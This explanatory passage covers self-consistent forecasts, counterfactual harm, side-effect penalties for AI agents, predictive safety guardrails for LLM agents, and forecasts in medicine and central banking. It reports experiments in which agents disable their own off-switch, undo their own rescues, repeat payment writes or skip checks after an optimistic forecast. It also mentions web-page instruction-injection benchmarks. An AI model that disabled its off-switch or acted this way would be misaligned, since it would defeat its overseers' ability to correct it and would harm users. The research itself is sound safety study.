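The set then contains exactly the outcomes that some way of narrowing the answer would produce. The empty set is also a part of C and stands for getting no answer, so the set of outcomes always includes the baseline.

Adding values to C can only add possible reactions. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a rule with this property has a smallest self-consistent set, even if people's reactions have jumps. The oracle reports that set, so it has no choice about what to report.

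The company that would earn 6 if investors saw no forecast shows how to find it. Heitzig's basic version covers numbers from 0 to 1, so first divide all profits by some upper limit, such as 50. In the original units, the search starts with the outcome when there is no answer and repeatedly adds the reaction to the latest value:

6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53, 9.92, … → 10.5.

If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, this gives the range of 6 to 10.5 mentioned earlier. Heitzig proves that the method works under two conditions. The reaction to single forecasts must be continuous and must never fall as the forecast rises. The reaction to a range must stay within the reactions to the single values in it.

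The second condition means that investors who read "6 to 10.5" will produce a profit between 7.8 and 10.5. The part of the range below 7.8 describes only what would happen if they got no answer. A reader who wants to know what will happen next could therefore take 6 too seriously as a possible result.

The first condition fails when a warning helps to prevent what it predicts. In the earlier hospital example, 35 percent of patients would be readmitted without a forecast. Each point of predicted risk cuts the real risk by half a point, so the self-consistent forecast is 23.3 percent. A forecast range of 23.3 to 35 percent would be wrong, because doctors who acted on the top figure would cut readmissions to 17.5 percent. If doctors' reaction to a range always falls between their reactions to the individual figures in it, the smallest self-consistent range that includes both 23.3 and 35 percent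 is 17.5 to 35 percent.

For the river town, the same method gives a range of 5 to 40 percent. Officials who act on the top figure open the gates, and those who act on the bottom figure leave them shut. The range is correct, but with a separate forecast for each plan, officials get the same two numbers and also know which one applies if they open the gates.

In the startup example, the smallest set leaves out 80 and 90 percent, although the oracle could make either forecast come true by announcing it. Repeated announcements starting from the 40 percent baseline lead down to 10 percent, as retraining did, and never reach those optimistic forecasts. The smallest unbroken range is 10 to 40 percent. If the oracle may report a set with gaps, Heitzig's calculation gives every value from 10 to about 26 percent, plus scattered values up to 40 percent.

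Heitzig also offers an even-handed rule, which reports the smallest self-consistent set that includes the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the startup, this gives 10 to 90 percent. In his model, people respond to the middle of a range, but a wide range pulls the chance of success back towards 40 percent. The startup has a 41 percent chance if people read "10 to 90 percent", but only about a 22 percent chance if they read "10 to 40 percent".

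The oracle can't use either rule to pursue a goal, but the designers' choice between them nearly doubles or halves the startup's chances. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision and leaves open which rule is better. Even with a fixed rule, the oracle still needs good predictions about readers. To find either range, it has to estimate how people would react to many answers it will never release, while the startup's actual result tests only its estimate for the answer they read.

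## Which harms does each forecast reveal, and which does it hide?

The river town's gate plan can go wrong in at least five ways, and no single forecast covers them all. The plan can flood the village, fail to remove a danger the town already faces, mislead people who read it, cause trouble when officials follow only part of it, or take the place of a better plan.

The table uses the earlier figures and assumes that officials open the gates half the time. "Residents caught" is the expected number of people on the town's lowest streets who are at home when the water comes in. The last row assumes that officials would have built a sandbag wall if they had never seen the gate plan. The wall would cut the town's risk to 0.15 and leave the village's at 0.02.

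| Harm | With the plan | Without the plan | Plan shown, people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect: the village floods | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Existing danger: the town floods | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| Reading the plan: residents caught | 15, if nobody reads it | 120 | 202.5 |
| Half-adoption: residents trust the plan but the gates stay shut | Hidden | Hidden | 360, averaged into the 202.5 |
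| Abandoned plan: nobody builds the wall | Hidden | Town's risk is 0.15, if the forecast includes the wall | Hidden |

Officials have to compare the first two forecasts to see that the plan lowers the town's risk by 35 percentage points and raises the village's by 28.

A forecast shows the harm caused by people reading the plan only if it includes those readers. Even then, the average of 202.5 does not show that 360 people are caught if the gates stay shut.

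Half-adoption can also mean stopping partway. If officials open the gates and then shut them when water reaches the village, the village's risk might stay at 0.30 while the town's returns to 0.40. That outcome is worse than either following the plan or ignoring it, and neither forecast covers it. Officials can see it by asking for a separate forecast of "open the gates, then shut them early".

Whether the gate plan appears to reduce or increase flooding depends on what the forecast without it includes. The plan reduces the expected number of flooded places from 0.42 to 0.35 if the alternative is to do nothing, but raises it from 0.17 to 0.35 if the alternative is the sandbag wall. The Corps' map of the 2011 flood with the floodway closed left out emergency barriers, so it would have hidden this kind of harm.

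### Two drugs with the same recovery rate

Philosophers commonly say that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. This is the same kind of comparison as the one between the gates open and shut. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this definition into a formula that a machine can use, and its main example shows that even a pair of accurate forecasts can miss a harm.

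A disease kills half of untreated patients. Drug 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. Drug 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either drug, 80 percent of patients recover.

| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Patients who recover but would have died untreated | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Patients who die but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0.10 |

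A forecaster would predict a recovery rate of 50 percent without treatment and 80 percent with it, whichever drug the doctor was considering. But drug 2 kills 10 percent of all patients, who would have lived without it, while drug 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in the expected outcome always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The difference between the two forecasts is therefore 0.30 for both drugs (0.30 − 0 for drug 1 and 0.40 − 0.10 for drug 2).

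Their formula for the harm done by action a, when the outcome was y and the default action is ā, is

h = Σ P(y* would have followed ā, given a and y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where U measures how good an outcome is for the person and the sum covers every outcome y* that the default might have produced. The "max" keeps gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but the two forecasts do limit the chance that an action causes a bad outcome. That chance is at least the rise in the outcome's probability, and at most its probability with the action. For the drugs, the range is 0 to 0.20, which is too wide to tell them apart. For the village, it is 0.28 to 0.30, so the two forecasts almost determine that chance. For the town, it is 0 to 0.05, so the gates might cause a few floods there even though they prevent many more.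 Engineers could narrow that range by running each simulated storm twice, with the gates open and shut, and counting the storms in which the town floods only when they are open. The count would be reliable only if the simulator were accurate about individual storms as well as averages.

Richens and colleagues suggest that an AI system should maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm, and λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. They tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trials, with giving no drug as the default. Doses slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

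The extra weight can lead to more deaths, though. A third drug might cure 85 percent of patients and kill 15 percent. It would save five more people in every hundred than drug 1, but 7.5 of the 15 it kills would have recovered untreated. With any λ above about 0.67, the system prescribes drug 1, even though more patients die. Many doctors would agree with that choice, but it is a moral judgement that forecasts can't settle.

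Ordinary caution about risk doesn't have the same effect. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an uncertain investment for a woman named Alice. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises variable returns never makes the $10 trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it reduces or cancels her investment. It treats market losses as though it had caused them. An assistant that minimises harm, measured against leaving her money alone, never lowers her expected return.

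### Harm compared with what?

The formula needs a default action, and people can disagree about which one to use. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. Few people would think she had harmed him, even though he would have been happier with them. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, she has harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle this by changing the default from "Alice keeps the clubs" in the first case to "Alice hands them over" in the second. They regard the default as part of the question, just as a drug's effect depends on whether it is compared with a placebo or another drug.

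Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level. They see it as an advantage that people can disagree about the level, because this explains many real disputes. In one example, a hospital's AI system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may agree about every probability but still disagree about the default level. The family argues that a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that the system makes fewer mistakes than humans overall, so the outcome should be compared with other results that could occur when the hospital uses the system.

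A similar problem arises when a self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds, but its driver would need up to 10 seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence, which injures the driver but saves him from the worse injuries he would have suffered if it had done nothing. He says he would have swerved around the obstacle if it had alerted him, and compared with that outcome, it harmed him.

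Simply comparing the two forecasts is unreliable when something else would cause the same harm without the plan. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp which rebels were about to attack. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing leaves the outcome no worse, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them. Similarly, if another dam would release just as much water whenever the town's gates stayed shut, the river village's risk would be 0.30 in both forecasts, and the plan would appear to do the village no harm.

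Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by holding the other party's behaviour fixed. With the second dam's gates held shut, opening the town's gates raises the village's risk by 28 points again. But they show that this can't be a general rule. In one of their stories, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a worse thief from taking $2. In another, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would blame the first thief but not the shooter, though the two stories have exactly the same causal structure. A planner can calculate harm with the other party's behaviour either held fixed or allowed to change, but people have to choose which one they are asking about, and readers of a report that gives only "harm: 0" can't tell which was chosen.

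### Agents that undo their own good work

The choice of default became a practical problem when researchers tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects. Designers can't list every vase that a robot shouldn't break. They can, however, subtract a penalty from its reward for changing the world more than the task requires:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance from the baseline).

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The agent could compare the present state with its starting state, the state that would exist if it had never acted, or the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action. The researchers scaled the results so that 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 meant the behaviour they feared.

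In one test world, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry diner while the agent walked to a goal. The agent was penalized when other states became harder to reach than they were from the baseline, which was the starting state. It took the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would have been an irreversible change. It scored 0, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty.

Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted fixed this but led the agent to undo its own work. In a second test environment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt to break. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent received a penalty for it at every step. Agents with several versions of this penalty scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no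 penalty. A flood planner built this way could likewise have a reason to flood the town after saving it.

The third baseline removes that reason because each action incurs a penalty only once, when the agent takes it. The rescued vase then becomes part of the new baseline. With a suitable distance measure, this version scored close to 1 in both worlds and in a third, where the agent had to move a box without wedging it in a corner.

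Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step also has weaknesses. If the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, a comparison made immediately finds nothing wrong. Krakovna and colleagues therefore forecast the future with and without each action and compare the two over time. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always harmless. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash that would spill the coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Likewise, a planner that wrecked the town's streets while building a flood wall might get no penalty if the flood would have wrecked them anyway.

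Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured distance differently. Their agent had a list of randomly generated goals, and the penalty for an action was the total change in its ability to achieve them:

Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i afterwards. The idea is that breaking things gets in the way of many goals, probably including the ones the designers forgot to mention. Even five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour in one of their tests.

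Their full method behaved well in all five of their gridworlds, while each version with one part changed failed at least once. The version that compared with the starting state blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. The version that compared with never having acted put the vase back. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled its own off-switch, because staying on didn't count as a loss. A simpler learner that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. It could always do so on the next step, so it measured little difference between disabling the switch now and waiting.

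These worlds had a few dozen states each and usually one thing the agent could break. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward ignored damage to existing green patterns, which counted as a side effect. With a single automatically generated goal in the penalty, the agent did 28 percent as much damage as an unpenalised one in the easiest building task. In a harder task, where new cells kept appearing at random, it did 39 percent as much damage and earned 11 percent more points.

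The other results were weaker. In a crowded version of the building task, the agent still did 63 percent as much damage and earned fewer points. In a task of removing red cells, it avoided only a quarter of the damage. With a large enough penalty, it stopped moving. A crude penalty for any change from the starting state limited damage well when nothing else was changing, but when new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned nothing.

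Researchers have since applied the idea to language-model agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use several weaker overseers to score each proposed action against a cautious default, such as deferring, and adjust the penalty until bad outcomes stay near a chosen rate.

### Agents that simulate an action before taking it

Side effects are now an everyday problem with agents that use computers. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Li's finding that leading agents repeated a write, such as saving a record, in 56 to 74 percent of episodes where the result of the write was still uncertain or the request had arrived twice. If the write is a payment, the customer may pay twice.

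Several teams have tried to prevent such mistakes by having a model predict an action's consequences before the agent acts. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for agents that operate phones, after screening the user's instruction. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses such predictions for agents that operate computers. Its example is an agent that gets one project running by upgrading the computer's main copy of Python. The upgrade looks harmless, but it breaks other software that needs the old version.

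Before each action, SafePred uses a language model to predict the action's immediate effects and possible later ones, then checks both predictions against written safety rules. If it finds a serious risk, the agent must propose a different action. Chen and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks. OS-Harm includes attacks as well as the agent's own bad choices, and WASP consists of attacks that hide instructions in web pages. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the rules.

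| Protection | OS-Harm | WASP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 54.8% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 77.4% |
| HarmonyGuard, which judges only the present state | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 97.6% |

SafePred cut the share of tasks with violations from 13 percent to 1 percent on OS-Harm and from about 45 percent to 2 percent on WASP. The agent also completed more tasks. But most of the reduction was possible without forecasting, and SafePred's advantage over HarmonyGuard was 5 or 6 percentage points. On tasks with delayed risks, where forecasting should help most, compliance rose from 93.2 to 100 percent. The published percentages fit a set of 44 tasks, so the improvement was three tasks. General safety instructions also raised compliance to 100 percent on these tasks, but the agent then completed hardly any of them. All these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer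 agents may be more or less safe to begin with.

False alarms were fairly rare. When Chen and colleagues had SafePred label recorded actions, it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the safe ones, compared with 2.5 to 6.2 percent for three guards that didn't forecast. If these errors were independent, a task with 20 safe actions would still have a 60 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Smaller models were worse predictors because they often treated reasonable exploration as dangerous. Chen and colleagues also found that the guard's performance was limited by its reasoning and its written rules.

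Later results are less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer agents on digital office work and simulated household chores. In one arrangement, the agent could request a forecast. In another, a guard checked actions before the agent took them and blocked those it classified as risky. The table compares this compulsory check with no forecasts.

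| Agent | Office work: safety score out of 100 | Household chores: completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made every agent safer on office tasks but helped only one with household chores. On the office tasks, it took about six times as much text processing, and GLM's completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. Optional forecasts did little good, and two agents' safety scores on the office tasks dropped when forecasts were available.

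To find out what the guards missed, Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict risks in recorded tasks. Several models missed many more of the dangerous cases when they had to predict risks beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because most actions are safe, so a model can score well by rarely predicting danger.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the guard's feedback to Qwen with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score on office work rose by another 3.5 points, though it completed less. When they inverted the forecasts, the safety score reached 90.1 but the completion score fell to 13.7, and an agent that does so little has few chances to break rules. They also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, so that the guard saw its actual effect. The safety score was then 84.7, slightly below the 85.1 with ordinary predictions.

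Much of the guard's benefit in that test therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent and making it reconsider, regardless of what the forecast contains. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a simulated household, where much of the benefit of imagining outcomes came from restating what the agent already knew. It also warns that an agent that trusts optimistic simulations may act when the conditions for the action aren't met. In Zhao and colleagues' records, an agent similarly took a forecast of zero risk as reassurance and went ahead without checking.

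SafePred also predicts only what will happen if the agent acts, not what will happen if it does nothing, so it can't detect when blocking an action leaves a worse danger in place. Suppose an agent is about to take down a web page that exposes customers' passwords. A guard may correctly predict that this will break links elsewhere on the site, and block it. The passwords then stay online, and the guard logs a prevented harm. The Scientist AI guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose does compare releasing an answer with withholding it, though it treats withholding as the cautious choice.

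### Harms missing from the model

Comparing two forecasts can't reveal a harm that both leave out. Suppose floodwater from the gates would wash farm chemicals into the village's only well. If the planner's model has no variable for the well, neither the forecast with the plan nor the one without it will include the contamination. The comparison will show no harm to the well, just as it would if the well were safe.

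*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives some evidence on how much the choice of variables matters. It compared planners that reject unsafe actions after simulating them in small artificial worlds. The safest planner used a model with a separate mechanism for each observed variable and treated actions as interventions. When the model had to learn its own variables, the same structure did worse than no structure. These results suggest giving the model the variables that the safety rules mention, but with some caution, because the paper corrects an earlier version whose main result didn't hold up, and its worlds are far simpler than a river valley.

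A penalty based on random goals could help with harms that the model represents but nobody asks about. If the model includes the well, poisoning it would interfere with every goal that needs clean water, so the plan would be penalized even though no official had mentioned drinking water. There would be no penalty if the model omitted the well.

The villagers who drink from the well are the most likely to notice that the model leaves out its water. If officials show them the plan before deciding, someone can ask about the water while there is still time to add it to the model.

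## What do medicine and central banking show about forecasts that assume a policy?

Doctors act on forecasts of a patient's chance of survival, which assume something about treatment, and central bankers act on forecasts of inflation, which assume something about interest rates. In both fields, people have misread sound forecasts because they misunderstood the assumption.

### Risk under current care

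A patient's "risk of dying" can mean the risk if doctors treat the patient, the risk if they don't, or the risk if they do whatever they usually do for such patients. A model trained on hospital records normally estimates the risk under usual care, because the records show what happened after doctors had made their usual decisions. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, write the recorded outcome as

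Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D),

where Y¹ is the outcome with treatment, Y⁰ is the outcome without it, and D is 1 if doctors treat the patient and 0 if they don't. The river town's 0.225, for officials who toss a coin, was an average of the same kind.

Forecasts that assumed patients would get their usual care nearly caused serious harm in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned from the records that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

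About 11 percent of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's data sets died. Suppose that 5 percent of asthma patients die in intensive care and 25 percent would die at home, and that doctors send 95 percent of them to intensive care. Their risk under current care is then

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 25 = 6 percent.

A hospital that sent home everyone with a risk below 10 percent would send these patients home, where a quarter of them would die.

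The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one data set, it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still decided against using the network on patients because, although they knew how to fix the asthma problem, they couldn't see what else the network had learned. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could find the number responsible in that model and change it.

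Their caution was reasonable. When Caruana and his colleagues later trained a more readable model on similar records, it also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, and they suggest deleting such terms from the model or having experts redraw them. Without the asthma term, the model would treat asthma patients like similar patients without asthma, which would remove a misleading figure but not supply the right one. Few of the records show what happens to asthma patients at home.

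The original figure was right for some purposes. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer setting aside money for patients' care would want the model to count asthma as lowering the risk of death, because the insurer needs to know what will happen under usual care. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what will happen without that care, and asthma patients have a lower risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

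### A model that ranks patients better as more of them die

If a hospital had sent asthma patients home, the deaths would at least have shown that the forecast was wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case, in which a model scores better on a common test of accuracy after it has done harm.

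In one hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It trains a model on its records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

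The table adds some invented figures. Half the patients have each kind of tumour.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% | 50% |

After the change, the share of all patients who survive for six months falls from 60 to 50 percent. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart and the model still ranks them in the right order. A centre that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

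Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this follows from ordinary conditions. Suppose doctors used to treat everybody or nobody, and now treat only the group with the better forecast. If the treatment never makes either group worse off, AUC can't fall. The change can help patients if doctors used to treat nobody, because the group with the better forecast gains a treatment, but it can hurt them if doctors used to treat everybody, because the other group loses one. The proof covers a model with a single yes-or-no feature, so it shows that the problem can arise, but not how often. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

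A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model forecasts 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30 percent now survive. But a useful model can fail the same check. If doctors give a preventive drug to people with a 20 percent risk of a heart attack and the drug halves that risk, the 20 percent forecast is too high because the drug worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if its use changed nobody's outcome, either because treatment stayed the same or because the change in treatment had no effect.

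The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, but that would make this case worse. The new model would forecast 30 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would keep denying them radiotherapy, and 30 percent would survive. The forecast would then pass every later test, and the model would be performatively stable in the sense discussed earlier.

Forecasting each patient's survival both with and without radiotherapy would prevent the mistake, because the centre would see that radiotherapy raises survival by 20 points for one group and not at all for the other. To test whether using a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring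 medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, which doesn't show whether patients benefit.

### Errors without a warning

Nobody at such a centre would see a reason to investigate. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that people usually look for mistakes after a forecast fails. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true, so any mistakes behind it are "errors without error signals".

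In one thought experiment, police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the forecasts essentially random, but nobody knows. One captain sends extra officers to the forecast areas. The officers record more crime there because more of them are looking, so the forecasts seem to be right. A second captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard shifts fairly, without changing how many officers patrol each area. After a month, her records don't match the forecasts, and she discovers the problem. A third captain sends officers away from the forecast areas to reduce the officers' stress, and her records don't match either.

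The first captain's forecasts changed the crime records without necessarily changing how much crime there was. An AI planner could benefit from a similar effect if officials inspected for damage mainly where it had forecast damage.

King and Mertens trace most such cases to what they call a process mistake, in which people treat something as beyond their influence when their own actions affect it. Splitting prediction and decision between people makes the mistake more likely. The data scientists think they are only predicting, and the captain thinks she is only responding to a prediction, so neither feels responsible for the result.

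But an error can go undetected even when everybody understands the process. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) discusses a coma patient for whom tests predict a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The patient might have died anyway, or might have recovered well with continued treatment. Each such death is consistent with both possibilities, so a hospital could use a bad test for years while the test's record looked perfect.

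The same pattern could occur on a larger scale in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. Suppose a model places stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure in that group. Their survival may then get worse because they never receive ECMO, and the hospital won't find out if the machines improve enough to save them.

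*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for cases where doctors had no AI prediction or continued treatment even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. Cases without a prediction resemble a counterfactual oracle's erasures, except that nobody chose them at random. Doctors who continued treatment despite a poor prediction may have seen something encouraging in the patient, which would create the same kind of confounding that made the river town's open gates look less useful.

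### One figure or two?

Zezulka and Genin attribute much of the trouble to ambiguous language. A doctor who hears "this patient is high risk" may take it to mean "unless you intervene", which is a reason to treat, or "whatever you do", which is a reason to give up. A model trained on ordinary records estimates the risk "if you proceed as usual", so it supports neither reading.

Their second example is an employment office with a limited number of training places. Suppose two workers each have an 80 percent risk of long-term unemployment under the usual practice of giving people like them no training. Training would cut one worker's risk to 50 percent and leave the other's at 80. A caseworker who sees only the 80 percent forecasts can't tell which worker training would help, and may turn both away as hopeless to avoid wasting money. Both would then probably stay unemployed, as forecast.

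In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that officials were less likely to send high-risk workers to the most effective courses, even though those workers stood to gain the most. Officials who wanted to help the neediest and those who wanted the best value for money therefore had less reason to disagree than they thought. Neither group could have seen this from a single risk score.

Zezulka and Genin reject two other remedies. One is to publish a forecast that stays correct after people react to it, which earlier sections called a self-consistent forecast. Suppose doctors read a forecast that 15 percent of asthma patients will die, and they send half of those patients to intensive care. With the earlier figures, 15 percent then die, so the forecast is exactly right. But ten more patients in every hundred die than if doctors had sent them all to intensive care.

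The other remedy is to choose whichever forecast leads to the best decisions. In an invented case, modellers want more women to get training. They know that caseworkers in Graz reserve training places for people at moderate risk, so they label more of the city's unemployed women as moderate risk. The caseworkers eventually notice that the figures have shifted, stop trusting them, and start reserving places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men.

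Zezulka and Genin would instead report Y⁰ and Y¹, the outcomes without and with the intervention, as accurately as possible, and let people with different values argue from the same figures. They assume that publishing these predictions doesn't change either outcome. They think this is usually realistic if the people who decide on a treatment don't also give it and patients don't hear alarming forecasts. The river town meets neither condition, because the officials who read the forecast also operate the gates, and residents can read about it in newspapers.

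They also concede that statistical methods struggle to forecast the results of interventions that nobody has tried. This limitation matters more for a planner than for a doctor choosing between standard treatments. If an AI system invents a new gate schedule, the town has no records of past storms in which anyone used it.

### Three interest rates a forecast can assume

A central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down, but the effect takes a year or two. The bank therefore has to forecast inflation, and the forecast has to assume some future path for the bank's own rate. The bank can assume that the rate stays where it is, follows the path financial markets expect, or follows the bank's own plan.

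Suppose a central bank's interest rate is 3.75 percent and its inflation target is 2 percent. If the rate stays unchanged, inflation will be 3 percent in two years. Each percentage point added to the rate lowers inflation by half a point.

| Assumption | Interest rate | Inflation in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rate | 3.75% | 3.0% |
| Path markets expect | 4.75% | 2.5% |
| Bank's own plan | 5.75% | 2.0% |

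The bank expects to hit its target, but a newspaper that reported the first figure, 3 percent, could write that the bank expects to miss it by half. That figure is a forecast without the plan. It looks alarming because it leaves out the bank's intended response, and it is also the bank's reason for responding.

Assuming an unchanged interest rate is simple and commits the central bank to nothing, but it conflicts with other parts of the forecast, because exchange rates and bond prices already reflect the rate changes traders expect. In 2004 the Bank of England shifted its emphasis to forecasts based on the interest rates traders expect, and the European Central Bank's forecasters switched to that assumption in 2006.

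Using the market path fixes that inconsistency, but publishing the forecast can change the path it assumes. Traders who see a forecast of 2.5 percent inflation can infer that the bank wants higher rates than they had expected. If they raise their rate expectation to 5.75 percent, the inflation forecast based on the market path falls to 2 percent. The Herald, in an explainer on the Bank of England's methods, described a forecast that can make itself "immediately out of date". Market prices also include compensation for risk, so they aren't a pure forecast of the bank's decisions.

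Other central banks publish their own interest-rate paths. New Zealand's began in 1997, Norway's in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. The forecast then describes what the bank expects, but it also makes public the bank's predictions of its own decisions. For several years in the 2010s, Sweden's path showed the rate rising while the bank cut it, and the rate fell below zero in 2015. At the US Federal Reserve, each policymaker submits a projection that assumes the policy they consider appropriate. The published projections therefore assume several different policies, and they may not match what the committee agrees to do.

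The Bank of England has avoided publishing its own path for interest rates. Responding to an outside review, the Bank of England (2024) explained that using a conventional assumption makes people less likely to mistake the path for one its policymakers endorse. The nine policymakers would also have to agree on a path. The Bank does calculate one internally, using an algorithm that weighs growth against inflation. According to MNI's *Bernanke review looks at BOE rate path scenarios*, Ben Broadbent, then a deputy governor, used it in a speech to argue that markets expected rates to rise too far.

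### The Bernanke review and what followed

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, conducted the outside review of the Bank's forecasting at its request after inflation surged. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and British forecasters. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate by common benchmarks.

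Several of the review's twelve recommendations concern what a forecast assumes. Bernanke advised the Bank to emphasize its central forecast less, since it assumed the market path for interest rates, and to say clearly when its policymakers disagreed with that path. He wanted the Bank to prepare alternative scenarios regularly, including some that compare different interest-rate policies, and publish some of them. He also warned against quietly adjusting a forecast to offset an assumption policymakers disliked, because this would mislead traders about where rates were heading. He called a switch to the Bank's own rate path "highly consequential" and left it for later discussion.

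The Bank committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. *Implementing Bernanke Report Already Underway But Still a Long Way to Go*, by Continuum Economics, describes an early step. The Bank worked out the best policy for each of several possible economies, then simulated what would happen if it followed the policy meant for one economy and faced a different one. A planner could usefully do the same for the river town by testing the plan for a mild storm in a severe one.

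Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that guidance on interest rates under different scenarios might raise the extra return that investors demand for holding British assets. He was writing in *The Bernanke Review*, King's Business School's collection of economists' responses.

In May 2025, the Bank published two scenarios beside its central forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank replaced the central forecast with three scenarios in April 2026, when war in Iran was making energy prices very uncertain. In the worst scenario, oil peaked at $127 a barrel and inflation at 6.2 percent.

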